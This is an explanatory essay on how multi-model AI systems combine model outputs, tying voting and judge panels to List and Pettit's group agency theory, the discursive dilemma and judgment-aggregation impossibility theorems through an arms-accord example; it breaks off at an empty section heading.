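# Group agency, judgment aggregation and exploitable inconsistency in multi-model AI systems

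## How several models are combined into one answer

A multi-model system is an AI system that produces one answer from the outputs of several models. These are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. They may come from different companies or be copies of one model with different instructions. People who build these systems hope that, as in a good committee, one model will catch what another missed and no single model's quirks will decide the answer.

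A committee can also contradict itself even when each member's views are consistent, a problem scholars knew about long before language models were combined in this way. Social choice theory, a field between economics and philosophy, studies how individual preferences and judgments turn into collective ones, and much of it concerns when such contradictions arise and what must be given up to avoid them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit drew on that work for a theory of groups as agents in their own right. The problem is also a practical one for AI systems, because outsiders deal with the combined answer. Someone who bargains with the system, bets against it or picks the order of its questions may be able to profit from a contradiction that none of the models would have produced alone.

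### Ways of combining

The simplest method is a vote. Three models get the same yes-or-no question, and the system returns the answer that at least two of them gave. Researchers use panels of this kind to mark the work of other AI systems. A good example comes from Microsoft, where Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tested how well AI products read Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For the harder half of the test they split the reference answers to 120 expert questions into 5,414 small claims. Three judge models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) then decided, claim by claim, whether the response under test stated it. Write 1 for a judge's yes and 0 for a no, and the panel's verdict is yes exactly when

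v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2.

The judges vote separately, and the panel decides each claim on its own. The judges disagree fairly often. When Shaik and colleagues dropped one judge, the remaining two did not match the full panel on 11 to 22% of the claims, depending on which judge was dropped. Most of the disagreement involved Gemini, which seems to have been the strictest judge.

When there are more than two possible answers, a system can choose the one with the most votes, even if it gets less than half of them (a plurality). Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, tried a range of voting methods on three multiple-choice tests and found that most needed only three voters to be effective. The size of the gain depended heavily on the model and the test, and some models gained almost nothing. The study used 2024 models, so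 the sizes of these gains are weak evidence of how much current models would gain.

When the answer is a number, the system can take the mean or the median (the middle value) of the members' scores. Suppose three judges give a legal memo 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 0.5. If the highest score rises to 1.0, the mean rises but the median stays the same, which is the usual reason for preferring the median. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models as legal advisers to simulated clients and took the median of three judges' scores. To avoid conflicts of interest, it excluded a judge when the model under test came from the same vendor, and averaged the two remaining scores. The median of two scores is the same as their mean, so it no longer protects against an outlier, and an error in one score shifts the result by half that error.

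A routing system instead sends each question, or each part of a job, to the model that handles that kind best. For example, it might send a satellite photograph to a model that is good with images and a treaty clause to one that is good with legal text. Goldman (2026), in *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*, reported that Perplexity Computer, a routing product from the AI search company Perplexity, drew on 19 models at its launch in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Gemini did deep research, xAI's Grok handled quick, light jobs, and ChatGPT 5.2 handled wide searches and recall over long texts. The models in such a system don't vote, and routing alone does not make different models' answers to related questions consistent, although a coordinating model may detect conflicts.

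A system can also have a lead model write the answer that the user sees, while the other models draft, advise or criticise. This was the most common arrangement among the 52 systems that Zhao and colleagues surveyed. They call it "dictatorial", a term from social choice theory, though the lead model may take all the other models' contributions into account. They object that the whole system then depends on one model.

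Researcher, the research assistant in Microsoft's Copilot office software, has a mode of this kind called Critique, which gauravanand (2026) announced in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. One model plans the work, searches and writes a draft, and a second model checks the sources and coverage and produces the improved report. According to Microsoft's help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT drafts and Claude reviews. gauravanand reports that on 100 research tasks the two-model version beat the single-model one by 2.58 points for factual accuracy and 3.33 for breadth and depth. However, Microsoft was testing its own product, and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, even though the system includes an OpenAI model. DLawBench's conflict-of-interest rule would have disqualified that judge.

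Researcher also has a mode called Council, which does not produce a single answer. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report, a judge model summarizes where they agree and disagree, and the user has to decide on a final answer. A small open-source program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy combines the models' work into one answer. According to his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, models from several vendors answer the same question, then review and rank each other's work, and a "Chairman" model produces the final response.

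The last method is debate followed by a vote. Three models answer, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again, and after a few rounds the system takes a vote. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) covers work up to February 2025 and finds that most systems end with a majority vote, a judge, or consensus, where no model objects to the proposed answer any longer. Almost all also stop after a fixed number of rounds, because models can go on disagreeing indefinitely. Some groups consist of copies of one model in different roles and others mix model families, and in some of the studies reviewed the mixing was the main source of the improvement. Debate can change the models' answers, but the system still needs a rule for combining them unless they end up unanimous.

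Real systems mix these methods. Karpathy's program has members rank each other and then gives the decision to a lead model, and Perplexity's product adds a coordinator to its routing. As far as the published descriptions show, neither Perplexity's product nor Microsoft's takes a vote, while both of the testing panels combine their judges by a fixed formula. The difference matters because most of the theory's theorems apply directly to a voting panel but need some care before they are applied to a lead model, which can write any answer.

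### The arms accord, and the terms it needs

Suppose three models, A, B and C, advise a government on an arms accord with a neighbouring state. The government has satellite photographs and the text of the accord, and it wants answers to three questions:

- p: launchers were moved into the zone.
- r: the accord forbids this.
- q: the accord is breached.

The first is a question of fact, the second a question of how to read a legal text, and the third is what the government will act on. All three models agree that q holds exactly when p and r both hold. (In a real dispute there would be other ways to breach an accord. Here there are none.)

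A, B and C are the *members* of the system, the models (or in other cases people) whose judgments it combines. Model A might answer yes to p, no to r and no to q. A *profile* is the full list of all the members' judgments, or of their rankings if they rank options instead of answering yes or no. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into one result, such as "accept whatever at least two members accept" or "accept whatever B accepts". A lead model fits this definition less well, because it may answer differently when given the same profile twice.

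The combined output is the *external position*, which is what the system as a whole asserts, prefers, quotes or accepts towards outsiders. The neighbouring state sees a statement that the accord is or isn't breached, along with whatever the panel has said about launchers and clauses, but it never sees that C had doubts about the photographs.

The *issue set* is the collection of connected propositions on which the members judge, in this case p, r and q together with their denials. The connections matter because if the three questions were unrelated, no combination of answers could be contradictory. Test designers can deliberately remove some of the connections between their questions. Shaik and colleagues, for example, count duplicate claims and compound claims (two assertions combined into one) among the defects that their question writers should repair. A benchmark also only has to produce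 a percentage at the end. The government can't remove the connections in its problem, because it wants to know about q, and q depends on p and r.

The literature has another name for the issue set, and the name causes trouble. Specialists in judgment aggregation, the part of social choice theory that deals with votes on connected propositions, call it the "agenda". Political scientists and students of elections use the same word for something else, namely which options or questions come before the members, and in what order. From here on *agenda* has only this second meaning, and the *agenda setter* is whoever makes that choice, inside the group or outside it. An official who asks the models about p, then r, then q has set a different agenda from one who asks only about q, although the issue set is the same. (Zhao and colleagues use "agenda" for the task that the models receive, which is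 a third sense and plays no part in what follows.)

Two standards apply to the positions of both members and whole systems. A position is *consistent* if everything in it can be true together, given the connections between the propositions. It is *complete* if it accepts either the proposition or its denial for every proposition in the issue set. If a model answers yes to p and declines to comment on the rest, its position is consistent but incomplete. When the two reports in Microsoft's Council disagree, the system's position is similarly incomplete, because the user gets both views and the system takes no side. The standards differ slightly for rankings. A complete ranking places one of any two options above the other, and a consistent one is transitive, meaning that if it places x above y and y above z, it also places x above z. Zhao and colleagues include both requirements in their definition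 of a ballot.

It helps to count the possibilities in the arms case. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight complete patterns of answers. Once a model has settled p and r, only one answer to q fits, so just four of the eight are consistent:

| p | r | q |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

If each of the three members holds one of these four positions, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible profiles. For some of these, a majority vote on each question produces a set of answers that matches none of the four positions.

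### Two different faults

When the panel's statement to the neighbouring state contradicts itself, the fault could lie in either of two places, and each needs a different repair.

An inconsistency can occur within a single member. Suppose model A's answers are that launchers were moved into the zone, that the accord forbids this, and that there is no breach. The contradiction is visible from A's answers alone. The repair also involves only A, which can be asked again, given better instructions, or replaced.

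The contradiction can also come from the aggregation rule. In that case each member passes the check individually, and only the combined result is contradictory. Asking the members again won't help, because none of them has made a logical mistake. Replacing all three with more capable models would help only if the new ones happened to agree more. The system has to combine the answers differently.

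The external position alone doesn't show whether a member or the rule is at fault, and it can be consistent even when a fault is present. If A gives the contradictory answers above while B and C say yes to all three questions, the majority says yes to all three, which is consistent and hides A's mistake. Someone who checks only the panel's statements will trust A more than they should, and may discover the mistake only at the next question, when B and C disagree and A has the deciding vote. Checking only the members' answers would miss a contradiction that the rule creates. It is therefore fairly clear that each member's answers should be checked first, and then the external position. If every member is consistent and the external position still isn't, the rule is at fault.

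Changes in a model's answers over time are a less clear case. A model may answer yes to p in the morning and no in the afternoon with the same photographs in front of it, so that two answers acceptable on their own contradict each other. This belongs with the member's faults, since it can happen to a model working alone, but total scores are a poor way to detect it. When Shaik and colleagues had their panel mark the same responses repeatedly, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points. This is good evidence that the score is stable but weaker evidence that verdicts on single claims are, because a change from yes to no and another from no to yes cancel out in the total.

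Both faults are also separate from error. If A, B and C all misread the photographs in the same way, as models with similar training may well do, the panel's judgments will be wrong even though they are consistent and complete.

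## When a group counts as an agent: List and Pettit's account

Suppose a diplomat says that the neighbouring state moved launchers into the zone, that the accord forbids this, and that there has been no breach. The neighbour can point out that she has contradicted herself and ask her to withdraw one of the statements. If three strangers in a queue each make one of these statements, they may well disagree, but none of them has to withdraw anything. A multi-model system could resemble the diplomat or the strangers, and outsiders can hold it to its statements only if it resembles the diplomat.

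List and Pettit (2011), in *Group Agency*, ask when a human group counts as an agent. They argue that some groups are agents over and above the people in them, and that nothing about this is mysterious. Their tests for agency depend on what a thing does, not on what it is made of, so one can also apply them to a group of language models.

### What an agent needs

On this account an agent meets three conditions:

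- It has representational states, which depict how things are (roughly, beliefs).
- It has motivational states, which specify how things should be (roughly, desires or goals).
- It can process these states and act on them, so that it intervenes when the world fails to match its goals.

The book's example, which Pettit reuses in later work, is a simple robot that stands cups and bottles upright on a table. Its sensors register that a bottle is lying on its side, its goal is for everything to stand upright, and it has wheels and a gripper to reach the bottle and stand it up. The conditions don't mention feelings or consciousness, so a fairly dumb machine can meet them.

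These states must also meet some standards of rationality. Champagne (2014), in *Group Agency*, a review of the book with the same title, explains that attitudes should fit the facts, each other and the agent's actions. The robot violates the first standard if it takes a fallen bottle for a standing one, and the second if it registers the same bottle as both fallen and standing. It violates the third if it registers the fallen bottle and has the goal of righting it, but drives off. The second standard matters most here because contradictions in an external position are failures of fit between attitudes.

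List, in *Collective Wisdom*, contrasts a well-organised expert panel with a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre. Each pedestrian has beliefs and goals, but the crowd has no procedure, such as a vote or a joint report, for turning them into a belief of the crowd. A shared purpose doesn't make a group an agent either. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when workers go on strike or villagers cooperate on a public good, they achieve something together, but the agents are still the individual workers and villagers.

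The expert panel has a procedure for reaching a position, so it can have judgments of its own. Its members can disagree, as long as the procedure still produces a position. The panel may lack goals, but List calls anything that has at least beliefs or judgments a "proto-agent".

In a review of *Group Agency*, Tuomela writes that List and Pettit take joint intention to be the basic way a group forms, meaning that people intend together to pursue a shared goal. Models in a panel usually haven't formed such an intention, because an engineer connected them. This probably doesn't disqualify them from being a group agent, since the three conditions don't mention how a group forms.

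### From the members' views to the group's view

List and Pettit argue that a group agent generally can't just believe whatever most of its members believe. Their argument has three premises.

1. The members' attitudes determine the group's attitudes, given how the group is organised. Philosophers call this relation *supervenience*: the group's attitudes can't change unless something changes among the members.
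2. A group agent needs consistent and complete attitudes on the propositions it deals with, whatever consistent and complete attitudes its members bring. List and Pettit call this "robust group rationality".
3. Suppose that the group's attitude to each proposition depends only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition, in the same way for every proposition, and that all members count equally. If the propositions are suitably connected, an impossibility theorem shows that some profiles then leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete attitudes.

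They conclude that the dependence has to be *holistic*, which means that the members' attitudes to all the propositions together determine the group's attitudes to all of them. They had made the same point in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), where they argued that the dependence must be "setwise" and cannot be "proposition-wise".

The arms panel illustrates this. Suppose it settles p (the launchers) and r (the clause) by majority and then derives q (the breach) from the results, which is known as a premise-based procedure. Model A answers yes to all three questions. B accepts only p and C accepts only r, so both reject q. Majorities accept p and r, so the panel announces a breach. If C then changes only its answer to r, the majority for r disappears and the panel announces that there is no breach. The panel's answer to q has changed even though no model's has, so it can't be a function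 of the members' answers to q alone.

A group can even hold an attitude that none of its members shares, an extreme case that List mentions. Suppose a breach had a third requirement, that the accord was in force at the time, and each model rejected a different one of the three. Each requirement would still have a two-to-one majority, so the panel would announce a breach that none of its members believes in.

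The argument depends on the words "in the same way" in the third premise. A panel could accept a proposition only when all three models accept it, and deny it otherwise. In the original arms case this always produces a consistent and complete position, because all three models accept q exactly when all three accept both p and r. The rule also decides each question separately. But it treats yes and no differently, so one sceptical model can block a finding of breach. A panel that always follows model A is also consistent, but it doesn't treat its members equally. As Tuomela reports it, List and Pettit prefer to give some propositions priority rather than treat them all alike, as the premise-based procedure does with p and r. Consistency therefore requires holistic dependence if a group treats its members equally and treats yes and no alike, but it doesn't require it of every group.

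### What "autonomy" means

List and Pettit say that a group agent has a mind of its own and is autonomous in relation to its members. They explicitly reject the view that the group is something over and above its members, which they call emergentism. In the arms panel, for example, someone who knows the models' nine answers and the rule knows everything there is to know about the panel's answers.

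List and Pettit have a narrower kind of autonomy in mind. Under the premise-based procedure, the members' views on the conclusion q are not enough to determine the group's view, because the panel's answer to q can change while theirs stay the same. Their views on q are also unnecessary, because the answers to p and r already determine the panel's answer. Tuomela objects that the members, or at least some individuals, still choose the procedure. That is correct, and in a multi-model system those individuals are engineers outside the panel. However, whoever chooses the procedure does not thereby choose what it will return about next week's photographs.

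List and Pettit also claim that one can't readily work out a group's attitudes from those of its members, which is harder to defend. Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that their core argument for this claim is invalid. They start from the premises that a group must often believe what few members believe, and that its belief in one proposition must often depend on the members' attitudes to other propositions. It doesn't follow that facts about the group are hard to derive from facts about the members. The arms panel supports Sylvan's objection, since anyone with the nine answers can do the calculation in seconds.

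The neighbouring state sees only the external position, though, and to predict what the panel will say next, it has little choice but to treat the panel as a single thing with views. It has to do this because its evidence is limited, which is not enough to make the panel an agent on List and Pettit's account, but almost everyone who deals with a multi-model system is in the same situation.

### Must a group agent be rational?

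In *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of List and Pettit's book, the economist Robert Sugden (2012) describes the aggregation of judgments as central to their analysis of group agency. The question in his title concerns the premise on which that analysis most depends, that a group agent must be rational. If a group can be an agent while its attitudes conflict, we can no longer infer much from the impossibility theorem about how group agents must work.

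Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, answers that a group agent needn't be fully rational. He calls a group's intention "rule-determined" if it follows from the members' attitudes by some rule, such as majority voting. In his reconstruction, List and Pettit argue that the aggregation results show that the group intentions people talk about can't all be both rational and rule-determined. Since they take all these intentions to be rational, they conclude that some aren't rule-determined, and so group agency doesn't reduce to the attitudes of individuals.

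Flanagan thinks that this relies on an unstated premise, that we can identify a group's intention without using a rule. We can do something like that with a person, because she can tell us what she intends without our knowing anything about her neurons. A group can speak only through a spokesperson, who has no inner access to the group's mind and has to work from the members' votes and a rule for counting them. If every group intention that we can identify is determined by a rule, then we have to give up the claim that all group intentions are rational.

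Flanagan supports this with the way people talk about courts. List and Pettit hold that we regard a group as an agent only if we think something is wrong when its attitudes are inconsistent. Yet lawyers routinely attribute a decision to a court because most judges voted for it, even when the published reasons show that majorities rejected the grounds the decision needed. Flanagan's example is *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, a 1949 US Supreme Court case in which a dissenting judge complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan does keep a minimum standard, because nobody would credit a group with an intention that ranks its options in a circle.

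A defender of List and Pettit can reply that the premise-based procedure is itself a rule, and that it never produces a contradiction in the arms case. Flanagan anticipates this reply and grants that such a rule makes the group's attitudes consistent, but he says rationality also requires reflection, in which the agent notices a conflict and considers which judgment to give up. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "rational" requires. Exploiting a system depends on its being inconsistent, whether or not it reflects, so the weaker notion of rationality is enough for assessing exploitability. Flanagan's evidence about courts seems right as a description of how people talk, but it doesn't make the contradictions harmless, because a court may have to apply its stated reasons in the next case.

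### Do group agents exist at all?

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, rejects the idea of group agency altogether. She prefers the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human group behaviour by how individuals coordinate on a common goal, such as hunting an antelope together. She argues that his group "we" is shorthand for individuals who have synchronised with one another, and that nothing more needs to exist. She then disputes three arguments she finds in *Group Agency*.

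The first is that treating a group as a single agent gives simpler explanations. Spiegel accepts that this can be useful but denies that it shows group agents exist. Her example is the laws of thermodynamics, which are simpler than a description of every particle in a gas but still reduce to statistical mechanics. List argues that if we can't explain how firms and states behave without ascribing agency to them, we have a provisional justification for believing that they are agents, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because we can't do physics without them. Spiegel would say that we can explain their behavior without ascribing agency, at least in principle. But her gas example doesn't obviously help her, since physicists who explain temperature by the motion of particles don't conclude that temperature is unreal.

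Her second target is supervenience. She argues that when majority voting fails to give a consistent result, the sensible conclusion is that these people have failed to form a group view, or that they should adjust the conditions on their voting. List and Pettit instead posit a group mind, she says, and support it with an analogy to the brain and the mind that assumes what they need to show. This is a fair complaint about the phrase "a mind of its own". It has less force against the formal point about holistic dependence, which doesn't rely on talk of minds.

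The last argument concerns responsibility. US regulators fined Facebook around five billion dollars over privacy violations, and List and Pettit's theory supports holding the company itself responsible as well as particular managers. Spiegel replies that penalties always fall on individuals, often on employees who knew nothing and lose their jobs. In a passage she quotes, List and Pettit answer that blaming the group gives its members a reason to restrain those who act for it. That answer works for people but is hard to apply to a panel of models, which have no wages or jobs to lose. For AI systems, Spiegel's preference for naming responsible people in advance seems stronger.

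Her objection makes little difference to whether outsiders can profit from a system's contradictions. An opponent can still bet against the panel even if "the panel believes there was a breach" is only shorthand for what some models and a program do together.

### List's comparison of groups and AI systems

List compares group agents with AI systems. Companies and self-driving cars can both be goal-directed agents without being individual humans, and he suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social instead of electronic. He also notes that both kinds collect inputs from different sources and need to be rational as wholes, though he leaves these technical similarities for others to investigate.

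List's main interest is responsibility. He cites the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry whose sinking in the English Channel in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List expects similar gaps in responsibility when AI systems act with considerable autonomy. He suggests regulators should allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

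List notes in a footnote that the comparison fails in one respect. People make up a group, so their attitudes determine the group's attitudes. The designers and operators of an AI system only cause it to be as it is, and their attitudes don't determine its attitudes in the same way. List therefore has no impossibility theorem for the relation between an AI system and the humans around it.

The engineers of a multi-model system stand outside it, as List describes, but the system is made up of its models much as a court is made up of its judges. The theorems about groups can therefore apply to the system's relation to its models, even though they don't apply to its relation to its engineers.

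### Four designs

A system must be more than an agent for others to be able to hold it to its word. In the last part of their book, as Tuomela summarises it, List and Pettit describe a further status, personhood. A person in this sense tells others what it thinks and wants, and then lives up to the expectations this creates. At a minimum, the system's earlier statements must affect its later ones.

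A voting panel that meets only once fails here. The judges in the Office benchmark, for example, ruled on each claim without regard to the other claims. Such a panel delivers judgments, so it might count as a proto-agent, but the goals belong to the researchers who set it up. If the arms panel works the same way, it may accept p on Monday, accept r on Tuesday and reject q on Wednesday, and no part of it will detect a problem. In that case the panel is not an agent that can be held to its word, so the neighbour should complain to the government that published the answers.

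The case changes if the panel keeps a record of its past positions and the record constrains its new ones. On Wednesday the program finds that a no to q conflicts with Monday's and Tuesday's answers, so the panel has to announce a breach or withdraw an earlier answer. Its answer to q now depends on the members' answers to other questions, which is holistic dependence spread over several days. Suppose the panel also has a standing goal, such as reporting every breach and raising no false alarms, and can issue reports by itself. Then it meets all three conditions, and the panel, rather than any one member, is the agent. Its commitments stay in force even if the engineers replace model B next month. The drawback is that the order of the questions can now decide the answers. If someone had asked about q first, the majority would have said no, and the panel could not later have accepted both p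 and r without withdrawing that answer.

A system that routes questions to specialist models can contradict itself without any vote. Suppose an image model reports that there are launchers in the zone, a legal model reports that the accord forbids them, and a general model, which treats the photographs as unreliable, reports that there is no breach. Each model is consistent. But each alone settles one question, so the system's position on a proposition depends only on its members' positions on that proposition, and nothing makes the answers fit together. The system may contain several agents, but it isn't a single agent that can be held to all three answers, even if they reach the user under one product name. If a coordinating model reconciles the answers before the system releases them, the system is closer to a lead model that consults others.

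A system with a lead model usually contains one agent, the lead model itself, so the system's external position is about as consistent as the lead model is. This leaves the question of whether the lead model and its advisers together form a further agent. Andric (2014), in *Can groups be autonomous rational agents?*, objects that List and Pettit's theory absurdly implies that a car and its driver form a rational agent over and above the driver. Whether or not this refutes the theory, the comparison fits a lead model that is free to ignore its advisers, because positing a second agent explains nothing that the lead model doesn't already explain. It would be different if the lead model had to accept the image specialist's reading of every photograph, because the system would then hold positions that the lead model might reject on its own.

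A lead model may answer differently when it gets the same advice twice, so the advisers' judgments and its own earlier views don't strictly determine the external position, and List and Pettit's supervenience condition fails. Ross, in *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), doubts that group agency needs such a strict condition and thinks a systematic feedback relationship between the group's rationality and its members' behaviour is probably enough. Even on his view, outsiders can hold the lead model to its word only while its earlier statements are in its context. If the operator starts a new session without them, or installs a different lead model, the neighbour will be dealing with a model that has no record of the promise.

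## The discursive dilemma and the impossibility theorems

Three consistent models can produce a contradiction just by taking a vote. In the arms accord case it happens when they answer the government's questions like this:

| | p (launchers moved) | r (accord forbids this) | q (breach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

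A thinks the launchers moved and that the accord forbids this, so A finds a breach. B agrees that they moved but thinks the accord allows it. C thinks the accord forbids it but doesn't trust the photographs. B and C therefore find no breach. Each position is consistent, but the majority holds that the launchers moved, that the accord forbids this, and that there was no breach, which matches none of the four consistent positions.

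This happens because the majorities for p and r are different pairs of models. A and B accept p, A and C accept r, and only A accepts both. A vote on q in effect counts the models that accept both p and r, so q gets one vote out of three and fails.

Six of the 64 possible profiles have this result, one for each way of distributing these three positions among the models. If every model picked one of the four consistent positions at random, a panel of three would therefore contradict itself about 9% of the time. The figure is about 15% for a panel of five and approaches 25% for very large panels. Real models don't answer at random, so these numbers are only a baseline, but they show that adding voters doesn't by itself prevent contradictions.

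### From the courts to any group

Legal scholars came across the problem in courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that deciding an appeal is essentially a group process and that existing theories of adjudication ignored this. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) discussed what is now the standard example. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only that the contract was valid, and one accepts only that the defendant did what such a contract would forbid.

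If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on each point separately and then apply the law to the results, he loses. This conflict between two reasonable-looking ways of reaching a verdict is called the *doctrinal paradox*. Voting on the verdict respects what each judge would have decided alone, while voting on the points gives the court a verdict that its own reasons support. When the two methods conflict, Kornhauser and Sager wrote, "judgment and reason are immediately and inexorably pulled apart". They recommended a "metavote", in which the judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more in this case, then vote on which method to use.

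Scholars disagree a little about when the paradox first appeared. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a review of the field, finds the example in the 1986 article and mentions a similar one from 1921. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, dates the paradox to an article that Kornhauser published alone in 1992. Mongin also points out that the contract case is a toy example. The real cases that Kornhauser and Sager studied were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical.

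Philip Pettit realised that the problem is not limited to courts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses his example of workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy the guard only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the guard, although each condition has majority support. This has the same form as the case of the breach with three requirements, in which the panel reports a breach although none of its models does.

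The questions needn't come up at the same meeting, as with the panel that answers on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes for lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and in September has to decide whether to cut spending on everything else. Such a group can follow the majority of its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its judgments consistent by sometimes overruling the majority. Pettit named this choice the *discursive dilemma*.

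Many authors use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin insists on distinguishing them. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two procedures, and describing it requires sorting the propositions into premises and conclusions. The discursive dilemma is a contradiction within a single set of judgments, regardless of which are premises.

In the arms case, the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma occur in exactly the same profiles, but they affect outsiders differently. Suppose the panel votes only on q and publishes nothing else. The neighbouring state reads "no breach", which is a consistent position. The doctrinal paradox remains, because the panel would have announced a breach if it had voted on p and r instead, but nobody outside can point to a contradiction. The discursive dilemma arises only if the panel takes a position on all three questions.

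Mongin also thinks that List and Pettit lost something when they turned the court's problem into a problem of logic. They write the legal rule as one more proposition ("the defendant is liable if and only if...") and let the judges vote on it. A court could then escape the contradiction by denying the law, although all three judges accept it. Mongin suspects that a legal rule is more like a command than a proposition, in which case the judges shouldn't vote on it. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) debated such matters with List and Pettit in *The Many as One*, but Mongin thinks the debate never made clear what exactly they disagreed about. For the arms panel, it seems best to follow Mongin and keep the connection between p, r and q out of the vote, since the models are there to assess the photographs and the text.

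### The theorem and its proof

A designer might hope that majority voting is to blame and that a cleverer formula would do better. List and Pettit proved that a large class of formulas fails. In the form that List gives the theorem in his review, there are four conditions on an aggregation rule:

- *Universal domain*: the rule returns a result for every profile in which each member's judgments are consistent and complete.
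- *Collective rationality*: the result is also consistent and complete.
- *Anonymity*: if the members exchange their sets of judgments among themselves, the result stays the same.
- *Systematicity*: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition and in every profile.

No aggregation rule meets all four conditions if the issue set contains two unconnected propositions, their conjunction ("both are true"), and the denials of all three. The arms accord qualifies, because everyone agrees that q holds exactly when p and r both do. Majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. The 2002 paper lists only three conditions because it builds collective rationality into its definition of an acceptable result.

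The proof for three members needs only the profile in the table above. Universal domain requires the rule to return a result for this profile. A and B accept p, A and C accept r, and B and C accept "not q", so each of these propositions has two supporters.

1. Let B and C exchange their judgments. By anonymity the result doesn't change. But now A and B are the supporters of r, and in the original profile they were the supporters of p. By systematicity, the group accepts r after the exchange if and only if it accepted p before. Since the exchange changed nothing in the result, the group accepts r in the original profile if and only if it accepts p.
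2. Let A and C exchange their judgments instead. Now A and B are the supporters of "not q", and the same reasoning shows that the group accepts "not q" if and only if it accepts p.
3. So the group accepts all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it holds that the launchers moved, that the accord forbids this, and that there was no breach, which is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept their denials. It then holds that there was a breach although no launchers moved and the accord doesn't forbid them, and this is a contradiction too.

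No possible result is left, so no such rule exists.

The proof applies to any rule that depends only on the number of supporters, including one that accepts whatever a minority accepts. It also extends to larger panels. A panel of five can be formed by adding one model that answers yes to everything and one that answers no to everything. Each of p, r and "not q" gains exactly one supporter, so their numbers of supporters stay equal and the proof still holds. Adding more such pairs covers panels of seven, nine and so on. The proof is even simpler for panels with an even number of members, because q and "not q" can have equally many supporters, and the rule would then have to accept both or neither.

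In a sequel, List and Pettit (2004) compare the theorem with Kenneth Arrow's result about rankings and conclude that neither is a straightforward corollary of the other.

Giving up anonymity is a poor way to avoid the impossibility. Mongin reports a stronger version of the theorem, by Pauly and van Hees, which shows that without anonymity the only rules satisfying the other three conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always copies the same member. Giving up universal domain is harder to judge. List and Pettit call the condition "scarcely contestable", which seems right for a panel that has to answer whatever questions come in. It is less obvious for three copies of one model, which may agree so often that the troublesome profiles hardly ever come up.

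Most critics have objected to systematicity. List and Pettit themselves admit that it is a demanding condition. Mongin goes further and denies that it has any normative standing. He calls the problem a trilemma, rather than a dilemma between listening to the members and being rational, because the theorem also needs systematicity. He objects that systematicity makes premises and conclusions interchangeable, although the premises are reasons for the conclusion and not the other way around. He surely has a point about the arms accord. The photographs bear on whether launchers moved, which in turn bears on whether there was a breach, and it would be strange to reason in the opposite direction.

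### Why it takes three propositions

Any two of p, r and "not q" can be true together, but all three can't. A set like this is *minimally inconsistent*, meaning that it is inconsistent but removing any one proposition makes it consistent. According to List, majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments if the issue set contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions.

Majority voting can be safe even when the questions are connected. Suppose the government asks a panel of models whether at least ten launchers moved, whether at least twenty did, and whether at least thirty did. Any inconsistent set of answers includes two answers that contradict each other, such as yes to twenty and no to ten. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, so if one majority said yes to twenty and another said no to ten, some model would have given both answers and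 contradicted itself. Consistent models can't do this, so majority voting is safe here however many thresholds the government asks about.

Three majorities can form without any one member belonging to all three. In the arms profile they are A and B, A and C, and B and C. The same can happen with any minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. If the members are divided into three equal groups, each group can reject a different one of three propositions in the set and accept all the others. Each group's position is consistent, because removing any one proposition from the set removes the inconsistency. Yet two-thirds of the members accept each of the three propositions, and everyone accepts the rest of the set.

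Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe studied rules that satisfy universal domain, collective rationality, systematicity and *monotonicity*, which means that additional support for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. They proved that every such rule is a dictatorship if the issue set contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, and that non-dictatorial rules are available otherwise. A designer can therefore check whether a panel is at risk by studying the questions before any model answers them.

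### Weakening systematicity to independence

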